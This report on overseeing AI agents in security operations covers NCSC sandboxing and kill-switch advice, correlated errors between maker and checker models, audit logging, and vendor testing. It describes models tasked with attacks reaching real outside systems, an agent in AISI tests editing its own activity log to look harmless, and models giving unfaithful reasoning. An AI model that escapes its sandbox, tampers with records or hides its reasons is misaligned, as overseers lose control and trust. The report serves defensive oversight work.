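Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. It also found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but in AISI's tests an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged its code. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on a real network could be better or worse. Anthropic is also assessing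 its own product, so METR's investigation should carry more weight when it appears.

None of these incidents involved a defensive product. The models had orders to attack and ran without their usual safeguards, so the cases are weak evidence about an agent that investigates alerts. They are much more relevant to autonomous penetration testers, which also have orders to attack. Anthropic's first search found that six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, ended up in somebody else's systems. At that rate, a company whose penetration tester made 100 runs a night would have one or two such runs a year. The rate could be far lower with a properly sealed network, but a buyer should ask the vendor to demonstrate that the network is sealed.

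### The NCSC's interim advice

The NCSC's advice of 20 August was partly a response to these incidents. On 4 August its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had said that detecting incidents after they happen would not be enough, according to the UK Defence Journal. The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

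Its starting point is that organisations should not rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, since these can fail and attackers can bypass them, Mascellino notes. A simpler reason, from the testing incidents, is that somebody may have switched the safeguards off.

The NCSC wants agents to run in sandboxes at all times, with network access denied by default and a list of permitted connections. Its four levels of network restriction range from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the language model running locally. The strictest level suits a flaw finder that searches a copy of the company's code. It would severely hamper an agent that investigates alerts, which has to query machines all over the network and may need to look up a suspicious file in an outside database. That agent's sandbox needs many openings, so limits on its credentials matter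 more. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, with the fewest permissions and the shortest-lived credentials the task allows. If the investigating agent has read-only access, a mistake or a takeover exposes data but can't shut anything down.

Turner reports that organisations may want to run agents only in office hours at first, when people are around, and extend them to nights and weekends later. This is awkward for a small SOC, which wants automation mostly for the hours when it is unstaffed. It could still follow the advice by letting the agent investigate at night but act only by day, and leaving urgent containment to fixed rules.

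The NCSC also says that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" at once. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, because the program often runs on the organisation's computers while the language model runs on a vendor's. The NCSC therefore recommends being able to cut both the link between them and the agent's access to the network. Any password the agent has copied elsewhere will also still work after the agent has stopped.

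A shutdown helps most when an agent works for hours. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published its package at about its 1,400th, so a monitor that detected the open connection would have had more than 1,300 actions to end the run. AISI took three days to notice its agents' behaviour but only about an hour to stop them. For a single fast action, such as the 26-second isolation at QNET, a shutdown comes too late and only a limit set beforehand can help.

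Shutting down a security agent also removes a defence, possibly during an attack. An intruder who can make the agent misbehave may want it shut down. The company therefore has to decide in advance what takes over, such as a few fixed containment rules, and whether machines the agent has already isolated stay isolated. If nobody has decided, the person who has to shut the agent down will hesitate.

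### Permitted but unwise

All of these limits compare an action with something a person wrote down earlier. They can't detect whether that person was wrong or whether the situation has since changed. Ghanem makes the same point about software, where checking a program against its specification won't reveal an error in the specification. Choosing which actions to permit is a separate task, and a guardrail will enforce bad choices just as reliably.

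Suppose again that the five o'clock payroll depends on the accounts laptop. At half past four, a technician's diagnostic tool sets off an alert with a score of 99%. The agent has permission to isolate laptops, this one isn't on the protected list, and it would be the first isolation of the day. The agent isolates the laptop until half past five, so people are paid late even though every limit worked. Adding the laptop to the protected list would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't isolate it if an intruder got in. Someone who knows about the payroll has to choose between those risks in advance or be reachable at half past four.

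## Whether another AI system can do the checking

Someone who knew about the five o'clock payroll could have kept the accounts laptop online, but a human reviewer may be slow, tired or asleep. A second AI model could review the first model's decisions instead. It would take seconds, it could check every action rather than a sample, and its checks wouldn't become less thorough after fifty requests. The Five Eyes agencies already accept that several agents may approve moderate-stakes actions without a human.

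*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents can replace human reviewers in software development. To reduce the risk of missed defects, it recommends running several agents, possibly based on different models, and accepting a change only if they agree. It concedes that when one family of models both writes and reviews code, the reviewer may overlook the kind of vulnerability that the writer tends to produce. A second model is therefore more useful if it fails on different cases from the first.

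### How an error gets past both models

Ghanem expresses this in a formula based on 1980s research into software reliability. Suppose one model, the maker, decides which alerts are harmless, and another, the checker, reviews those decisions. For each kind of attack, let b be the probability that the maker wrongly calls it harmless, and t the probability that the checker misses that error. If neither model influences the other, an attack of that kind gets past both with probability b × t. The overall escape rate is the average of b × t over all attacks, written E[b·t].

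Multiplying the two average error rates, E[b] × E[t], generally gives a different answer. The gap between the two is, by definition, the covariance of b and t, so

E[b·t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the attacks that fool the maker also tend to fool the checker.

For example, suppose half of all attacks are easy to recognise, such as well-known malware, and half are hard, such as an intruder copying LSASS's memory with a signed Windows component. On the hard attacks, b is 0.18 and t is 0.36. On the easy ones, b is 0.02 and t is 0.04. For 10,000 attacks, that gives:

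| Kind of attack | Number | Maker's errors | Errors the checker also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5,000 | 900 | 324 |
| Easy | 5,000 | 100 | 4 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 328 |

The maker is wrong on 10% of attacks, and the checker's average miss rate is 20%. If their failures were independent, 2% of attacks would escape both, but 3.28% do. The coincident-failure ratio is therefore ρ = 3.28/2 = 1.64. Dividing the checker's miss rate on the maker's own errors (32.8%) by its miss rate on errors spread evenly over all attacks (20%) gives the same ratio.

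Two models can miss the same attack even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are hard for any model to detect. Ghanem argues that shared training makes the problem worse, since a model is unlikely to flag a pattern it tends to produce itself.

A checker with a high ρ can still be useful. This one catches about two-thirds of the maker's errors. A checker that missed half of all errors, whatever the attack, would have a ρ of only 1 but would let through 500 attacks instead of 328. The best checker would be strong where the maker is weak. If this checker's two miss rates were swapped, only 72 attacks would escape and ρ would be 0.36.

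If attackers learn which attacks are hard to detect and use only those, 648 in 10,000 get past both models, about twice as many as before.

### Measuring ρ with planted errors

A SOC could measure ρ for its own two models. Ghanem's protocol, adapted to alerts, would work roughly like this:

1. Run a varied set of simulated attacks past the maker and keep those it wrongly calls harmless. These are its own errors.
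2. Take a random sample from the same set and attach a false "harmless" verdict to each, with a plausible explanation, much as Bono did in Microsoft's phishing trial. These are the planted errors.
3. Add some events that really are harmless, because a checker that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
4. Show the checker all of these in random order. Divide its miss rate on the maker's own errors by its miss rate on the planted ones.

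The choice of planted errors can change the result. If they all involve hard attacks, the checker misses 36% of them and ρ is 0.91, which makes the models look independent. Testing with planted errors alone is also misleading. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss many of the errors made by the particular maker it checks.

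The test also needs a lot of errors. With 50 of each kind, the checker in the example would miss about 16 of the maker's own and 10 of the planted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 of each, it would miss about 66 and 40, which is much more convincing. But a maker that is wrong 10% of the time has to judge about 2,000 simulated attacks to produce 200 errors.

Ghanem wants ρ measured separately for each class of flaw, and again whenever either model changes. The test cases should stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could work around them. All this is a considerable burden for a small SOC, which will probably have to ask its vendor for the figures.

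### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Researchers first tested the independence assumption on human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides each answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. After analysing the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would not have done much to reduce these shared failures.

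Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of one million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

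That average makes voting look somewhat better than it is, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures by the 48, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. Many programs from different companies' agents made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

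*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, similar to what Brilliant and colleagues found about people. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. No combination did better than the best single model, so a company may gain more by buying a better model than by adding a second one.

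### Models that judge the same cases

Studies of models as judges are closer to the proposal than studies of voting programs, which don't review each other's work. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. When the researchers read the judgements from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the judgements a second way. Each model's own accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

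Large panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With an average error correlation φ, a panel of k judges is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some of those errors may reflect the task, since people also disagree about such sentences. But the result weakens the case for treating agreement among several agents as enough to approve a change.

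Testing models in pairs can also lead to underestimates of how often every model in a panel fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. This is a small number of problems, and a few of them could have faulty answer keys.

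Researchers disagree about whether models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they do, even across developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

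But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, perhaps because strong models avoid the simple errors that weak ones share. Results may simply differ between contest problems and multiple-choice questions, and none of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. A rising ρ doesn't necessarily mean that more attacks escape. If the maker's error rate in the earlier example halved to 5% while ρ rose to 2.5, 2.5% of attacks would escape instead of 3.28%.

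Almost all this evidence comes from code, tests and exam questions. None of it measures two models responding to a live intrusion, where both may lack the same facts and an attacker may have written some of their input. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether models that build, defend and test the same software fail together.

### Making the checker different

Buying the second model from another vendor helps somewhat, but many errors are still missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from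 its being a different model. Song also worked alone and couldn't verify some of the records of same-model reviews.

Models from different vendors may still be similar. Ghanem notes that vendors train on much of the same public code, sometimes build on the same base model, and test against the same benchmarks. Their products may also use the same logs and threat lists. If a second vendor's model is given only the same alert about the accounts laptop, it will still lack the information about the technician and the payroll. A model from the original vendor might catch the mistake if it had access to the IT department's job tickets and the finance calendar. Giving the checker different information could therefore matter more than switching vendors, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

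A fresh session can also help a model check its work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented 14 models with identical errors, either as their own work or as the user's. They often corrected the user's error but not their own. Anthropic similarly found that separate copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence from its test better than the original run had. The effect isn't reliable, since Song found no significant benefit from a fresh session. But models can still catch many flaws in their own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), they recognised 70 of 89 proven vulnerabilities when asked to look for them.

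Many security products instead keep one shared record, which every agent reads and adds to. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) explains that most systems with several agents work this way. Researchers have found that agents doing other kinds of reasoning task conform to earlier answers and pass early errors along. A checker should therefore get the original logs and reach its own verdict before it sees the maker's, for the same reason that a human reviewer should.

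The SOC also has to decide what happens when the models disagree. If either can block an action, the pair catches more errors but also blocks more legitimate actions. If disagreements go to a person, that person sees only the cases that one model got right. An error that both models make looks the same as a correct decision, so people also need to audit a sample of the cases where the models agree.

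Gorbett and colleagues offer an additional test that is easy to run. They ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A SOC could ask both models whether a login came from the employee, and separately whether it came from someone else. This finds some shared errors without anybody knowing the right answer, but it misses those where both models give wrong answers that are consistent across the two questions.

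### Fixed rules and proofs

A checker that isn't a language model is more likely to fail on different cases from the model it checks. A sanitiser, for example, watches a running program and reports when it misuses memory. It works by fixed rules, so a convincing explanation from the model that wrote the program has no effect on it. Ghanem prefers such tools to a second model wherever they apply.

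Automatic checks miss some kinds of fault. A sanitiser can't detect that a program lets the wrong employee read the payroll, because the flaw causes no memory error. Tests have similar gaps, which is why some faulty patches passed every automatic check in Zhang and colleagues' study.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Researchers have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof still depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the system, and on the specification being right.

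AI makes proofs much easier to write, but a model can also write a proof that shows nothing useful. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions: whether the proof checker accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what people wanted. A model could define "safe" as a condition that is always true, then prove that its program is safe. The proof would pass only the first two tests. Somebody has to read the definition to notice the problem, although the definition is usually much shorter than the program.

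In a SOC, these tools are better at checking actions than verdicts. Before a firewall change, software can check whether the payment server will still be able to reach the bank. After a patch, it can confirm that the old exploit no longer works. But no fixed test can determine whether the program on the accounts laptop belongs to an intruder or a technician. A second model would be most useful for answering that kind of question, but its independence is also hardest to establish there.

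### What people still have to do

Ghanem concludes that other checkers can do much of the reviewing, which leaves people with three jobs that don't require them to approve individual actions.

The first is deciding what the system should do. Two models can agree that isolating the laptop follows the rules, but the company should decide whether a late payroll is worse than a possible intrusion. Ghanem supports this with Ron and colleagues' finding that shared failures clustered around hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. That finding supports the point only partly. One clause about angles was ambiguous, and its author could have fixed it, but the most common fault was the mistake about circles, which an ordinary test could catch. The stronger argument is that the people who own and depend on a system are entitled to choose its purpose, even if a model would choose well.

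People also have to answer for the result, and adding a checker gives investigators another log but no additional person to question. The accountable owner, who chose the two models and decided how high a ρ was acceptable, should be able to show the measurement behind that decision.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the system from outside, even when neither model has flagged a problem. That person needs some evidence that doesn't come from the models. If twenty employees called the help desk within five minutes, that would be a good reason to stop isolating laptops, provided the help desk could reach someone with the authority to do it.

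## Whether the system's decisions can be audited

After the help desk reaches someone who can stop the lockouts, the company still has to find out why they happened. It needs good records to trace a particular locked account back to the evidence and settings behind it. It also needs good tests to estimate how often the product is wrong in general, both before it signs the contract and whenever the vendor changes the model. Vendors control many of the records and tests the company needs.

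### One wrongly locked account

At 16:32 on a Tuesday, the software disables an accounts clerk's login. It has linked a sign-in from an address the clerk never used before with a program that read LSASS's memory on the same laptop eleven minutes later. Both events were harmless. The company had moved to a new VPN provider that morning, and the program was a technician's diagnostic tool. An analyst restores the account at 17:20, and the accountable owner asks what went wrong. To answer, an auditor would need roughly this record:

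| Part of the record | In this case | What the auditor can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Both log entries, as the software received them | Whether the data were wrong or the software misread them |
| Searches | The address returned no earlier sign-ins; no search of the IT department's job tickets | Whether the software looked far enough |
| Model and version | The exact dated version and its settings | Whether a recent update changed the outcome |
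| Rule or prompt in force | Disable an account if both signs appear within 30 minutes | Whether the software followed its instructions |
| Confidence | 0.93, against a threshold of 0.90 | How close the decision was |
| Action | Account disabled on every system | Whether a milder action would have done |
| Authority | The line of the envelope that allowed it, and who approved that line | Who answers for it |
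| Times | Each event, the decision, the action and the notice to the clerk | Whether a person could have stepped in |
| Reversal | Restored by an analyst after 48 minutes | How long the harm lasted |

This record shows that the rule worked as written and that nobody had told the SOC about the new VPN, which suggests the model was not at fault. Retraining the detector would waste effort, but a message from the IT department before the next change would probably prevent a repeat. The auditor needs the rule as it stood at 16:32, since an administrator may have edited it by Wednesday.

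Software normally records only what it did, so a log can easily omit the fact that it never searched the job tickets. Dykstra lists visible "residual unknowns" among six conditions that make partial understanding of a system accountable. Here, that would mean a line in the log stating that the software had not checked for planned IT work.

Dykstra also recommends different views of the record for different roles. An analyst needs all of it. The help desk needs the reason for the lockout and the name of someone who can lift it. The clerk should at least learn that the alarm was false and how to contest the next one. Few people should have full access, partly because the inputs may include private messages, and partly because an intruder who can read the whole record learns which behaviour sets off a lockout.

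### Records that nobody can quietly change

An administrator who wrote a bad rule has a reason to edit the log, and so does an intruder. In AISI's test last summer, an agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to protect detection logs from tampering, and the usual method is to chain the records together.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. For record number n, the logging program computes

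fingerprint(n) = hash(fingerprint(n − 1) + record(n))

Because each fingerprint depends on the one before it, altering record 500 changes fingerprint 500 and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company also sends the latest fingerprint every few minutes to a system that its administrators can't alter. An auditor recomputes the fingerprints from the log and compares them with those copies.

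Anyone with control of the log can still rewrite what it has recorded since the last copy. The automatic response at QNET took 128 seconds, so if the log is copied every five minutes, a similar response could start and finish between copies. The chain also can't show that a record was true when the program wrote it. The separate program that checks and carries out the agent's requests should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to write to it.

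### Running the decision again

An auditor may want to rerun the same model on the same inputs to see whether it locks the account again. This works every time with a fixed rule of the kind Hutchins favours, but it often fails with a language model that runs on a vendor's computers. The vendor may have replaced the model while keeping the product's name. Models also choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If the agent consulted a threat list or logs, the list may have changed since, or the logs may have expired.

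Researchers avoid some of this problem by recording more. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested several designs of alert-triage agent and reports the dated version of its main model (GPT-4.1, from 14 April 2025) and the temperature used for each design. A SOC should keep the same details, along with everything the agent's searches returned. The vendor may still retire the old version, so the record has to be understandable without rerunning the agent.

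When a decision can be rerun, one repeat isn't enough. If the model locks the clerk's account in 11 of 20 replays, the original decision was close to a coin toss, and the company would want to know that even if the lockout had caught a real intruder.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Dykstra warns that a model's explanation of why it locked an account may be incomplete, or may come after the fact and not match the process that produced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

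Those models date from early 2025 and the questions weren't about security, so the percentages won't apply to a current SOC product, but an auditor can still use the method. The auditor can remove the unfamiliar address from the saved inputs and run the case again several times. If the model locks the account just as often, the address wasn't the reason, even if the model's explanation cited it.

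Auditors can also check an agent's stated reasons against the searches it ran. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded network activity through a working SIEM. Five agent designs investigated the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The agents chose their own searches, decided whether to close each alert or pass it to an analyst, and justified each decision in writing. The best design wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70.2%.

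The logs of those 6,235 investigations help explain why. Agents of one common design read each search result before choosing the next search. They closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of their searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Some attacks may also be harder to investigate and leave fewer records, so the empty searches may not have caused all of those errors. Even so, a justification such as "no related suspicious activity" is very weak evidence if the log shows that every search came back empty.

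Asking the agent to review its own decisions made the results worse. One design changed 157 decisions during its review, and 132 of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Another reversed itself 95 times, including 74 times without retrieving anything new. An auditor can find these reversals only if the log keeps both the first and last verdicts, with the evidence in order. The paper's own design keeps this record in a ledger that its agents can add to but never overwrite.

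### What product tests measure

A company can use records to investigate mistakes after they happen, but before buying a product it mostly relies on testing laboratories, whose results can be hard to tell apart. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) covers tests of six endpoint products for large organisations between April and June. All six scored 100% for leaving legitimate software alone, and between 96% and 100% for protection. A perfect score does not rule out mistakes, since a product that blocks none of 100 harmless programs in a test could still have a true error rate as high as 3%.

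AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) is closer to a SOC's work because it checks whether alerts are manageable and give an investigator enough context. Nine products passed. The laboratory sends private feedback to vendors whose products failed but doesn't name those products. This probably persuades more vendors to enter, but a buyer can't tell whether a missing product failed or never took part.

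The best-known test of products against a whole attack is MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2019. MITRE's staff imitate a known group of attackers step by step on a test network and publish what each product detected or blocked, without ranking the vendors. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) likens it to an open-book exam because MITRE announces the threat beforehand. According to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, vendors in the 2024 round also had a day to change their configuration and try again, which a customer under attack can't do.

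MITRE began tracking false positives in that round by adding harmless background activity. According to MITRE, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Techzine reports that some vendors had turned all kinds of noise into alerts, a setting that would overwhelm a real security operations center.

The 2025 round included a stricter test in which every activity was harmless and any block counted as an error. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* names three of the 11 vendors whose products blocked something: Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos. Sophos also reported detecting every step of the attacks, and it later scored 100% on legitimate software at SE Labs. The tests differ in date and method, but a buyer who had seen only the perfect scores would not have known that Sophos's product had blocked harmless activity,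 which is the error that matters most to the accounts clerk.

MITRE dropped another 2025 test, in which an attacker changes which identity systems trust each other, because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration. If the testers can't tell the two apart in a network they built themselves, buyers can't use a score to predict how the product will treat their own technicians.

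### The vendors that stayed away

The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's evaluations of threat detection products fell from about 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that taking part uses a lot of staff time, that MITRE may have made the test too hard, and that it had let its annual forum with vendors lapse. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which stayed in, said the tests had turned into "vendor theater".

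A voluntary test tends to lose participants when it is hard, but difficulty doesn't obviously explain every withdrawal. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said that its product had detected 100% of techniques in the previous two rounds, so the company had little to gain from another perfect score and would have been embarrassed by a lower one. In 2024, about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps, according to Techzine. In 2025, the average detection rate was almost 100%. Some of that improvement may be real, but weaker participants had also left.

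MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026 to support the programme. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) describes PIVOT, an alternative that the British laboratory SE Labs launched in September. PIVOT imitates complete attacks by known groups and separates products that stop an attack early from those that detect it but let the intruder carry on. The participants named so far include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, but not Microsoft or SentinelOne. Results are due in January 2027. According to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, PIVOT also, unusually, measures what defenders can understand during and after an attack, which is much of what an audit needs.

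Vendors still choose which results to advertise. Field Effect (2026), which sells managed detection, announced in May that it was joining MITRE's 2026 evaluations. The announcement gives its mean time to detect in an earlier MITRE test as 11 minutes, and elsewhere advertises a median of 18 seconds. Both can be true, because a few slow detections raise a mean far more than a median, but a buyer planning for slow detections needs the mean.

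### Benchmarks for AI analysts

Those tests mostly cover products that detect and block. Researchers use separate benchmarks to test language models on analysts' work, and the four below differ in how much of that work the model has to do.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it must do | What it doesn't have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | A report on malware or on a group of attackers | Answer multiple-choice questions | Find the evidence |
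| ExCyTIn-Bench | Tables of security logs | Answer a question about an attack | Decide whether there was an attack |
| SIABench | An alert and the network traffic behind it | Decide whether the alert is real | Search the rest of the network |
| ALERT-BENCH | An alert and a searchable SIEM | Close the alert or pass it on | Find attacks that raised no alert |

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali et al., 2025) reported that models correctly answered 23% to 34% of the questions on malware, and 43% to 53% of those on threat reports when they read the pages as images. These scores are less bad than they sound, because a malware question can have up to ten right answers and the model has to pick all of them and no others. The models tested date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what a company could buy now. The malware ran on a 32-bit version of Windows 7, which few SOCs still defend.

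Results were better on SIABench, the benchmark from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), where GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and still caught most real attacks. However, its two test sets held only 100 and 35 alerts, and half of the alerts in the larger set were real attacks, compared with about one in 10,000 in a large SOC.

ALERT-BENCH is the closest of the four to live triage, and its results show how much the rarity of real attacks matters. In the paper's own design, one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides, with stronger evidence needed to close an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, or 1.2%, so roughly 95% of the alerts it sent to analysts were real. If only one in 10,000 alerts were a real attack, the same error rates would send analysts about 117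 false alarms for every 10,000 alerts, which is still far fewer than reading them all.

The 3.1% also needs some caution because the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, and only two involved an intruder gaining higher privileges. The result therefore provides very little evidence about stolen password hashes. However, a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well as GPT-4.1 in this design, so how an agent organises its investigation may matter more than which model it uses.

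### Testing in the buyer's own network

In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that vendor claims, demonstrations and limited testing aren't enough. It tells organisations to test a tool in their own environment before relying on it, under conditions that include noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. It also lists 38 questions for vendors. The table paraphrases nine and applies each to software that can lock accounts.

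| Question for the vendor | What to ask for in this case |
|---|---|
| Which security outcomes does the AI measurably improve? | Wrongful lockouts and missed attacks at existing customers |
| How do you validate it in real operations, outside the lab? | Results from companies of similar size, including bad ones |
| Which features work today, and which are planned? | Proof that the restore function is among the first group |
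| What does it assume about data and systems? | Whether it expects employees to use familiar addresses |
| How does it communicate uncertainty or missing information? | A record of what it didn't check |
| How do you log and reconstruct its decisions after an incident? | A full reconstruction of a lockout that the buyer picks |
| Who is accountable for an error, and how do you investigate it? | A named contact and a deadline |
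| Which outside models and services does it depend on? | The model behind each decision, by exact version |
| What happens if the AI fails or produces unreliable output? | A drill with the AI switched off |

None of the 38 questions directly covers whether the vendor will give notice before changing the model, or whether it will keep the old version available so that customers can rerun past decisions. Buyers should add questions about both.

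Notice of an update matters because the update can change which mistakes a product makes without changing its score. A company could keep 300 past cases with known answers, including the clerk's, and run them through the new version in shadow mode. The old and new versions might each make six mistakes, even though the new one fixed five old mistakes and made five new ones, perhaps all in the finance department. Comparing the versions case by case would reveal this. The company should keep the set secret from the vendor and add recent cases to it, because the old ones don't include new kinds of attacks.

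No single customer can check a claim such as Microsoft's 99% precision. A company would have to review 299 automatic isolations in a row and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that precision is at least 99%. At 20 isolations a year, that would take about 15 years, and the vendor will have replaced the detector many times by then. Only the vendor or someone with data from many customers can measure such a rate.

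### Who should hold the evidence

Vendors have a reasonable case for keeping some of that evidence private. If they published the exact signals and thresholds behind a lockout, attackers could stay just below them. The Australian guidance warns about attackers who evade a model or extract a copy of it. A list of the attacks that a product missed last quarter would show criminals which attacks could succeed until the vendor fixed the gaps. Records from other customers contain those customers' secrets, and outside tests take engineers away from improving the product.

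A vendor that measures its own product's errors has an interest in finding few. Attackers can often buy the product, or steal access to a copy, and test their tools against it until one gets through. Customers have less time for such tests, so secrecy about how the product works may leave them knowing less about it than a determined attacker does. People who are wrongly locked out, such as an accounts clerk, have no contract with the vendor.

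The argument for secrecy is strong for detection rules still in use and much weaker for other information. A vendor can publish how often its product locks out innocent users, and how that varies between customers, without revealing how the product detects anyone. Most of the clerk's record describes the customer's own network and settings. The vendor could copy the record to storage the customer controls as soon as the software acts, so that the evidence remains available after a dispute or the end of the contract. If a record must include sensitive detection logic, the vendor could seal that part and open it only for an agreed examiner.

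Examiners of this kind already exist for other purposes. Dykstra points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, which can give buyers structured evidence about things they could never inspect themselves. PIVOT plans something similar on a smaller scale, letting analysts from the research firms Gartner and Forrester check the underlying evidence before publication. The analysts will check the laboratory's tests, but not a vendor's records of what its software did to real customers. A small company has little power to demand those records alone. Large buyers, insurers and governments could make access a condition of purchase, and smaller customers would benefit if vendors then offered everyone the same terms.

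## What has happened when oversight failed

Vendors seldom have to disclose what their software did to a customer, but they usually explain an outage that makes the news. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and SentinelOne each published a timeline after a failure that affected customers around the world. Outside investigators have also examined failures at two public bodies. In a Maryland school system, police confronted a student after reviewers had cancelled the alert about him. In Ireland's health service, staff had warnings for weeks before ransomware shut down its systems. Of these five failures, only the one at the school began with a mistake by a machine-learning model.

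### A faulty file on 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's EDR sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory read can crash the computer. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It also released small files of detection patterns, which tell the sensor what behaviour to look for, but did not stage them.

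At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Lawsuits followed. CrowdStrike's timeline doesn't record when its staff first noticed the crashes.

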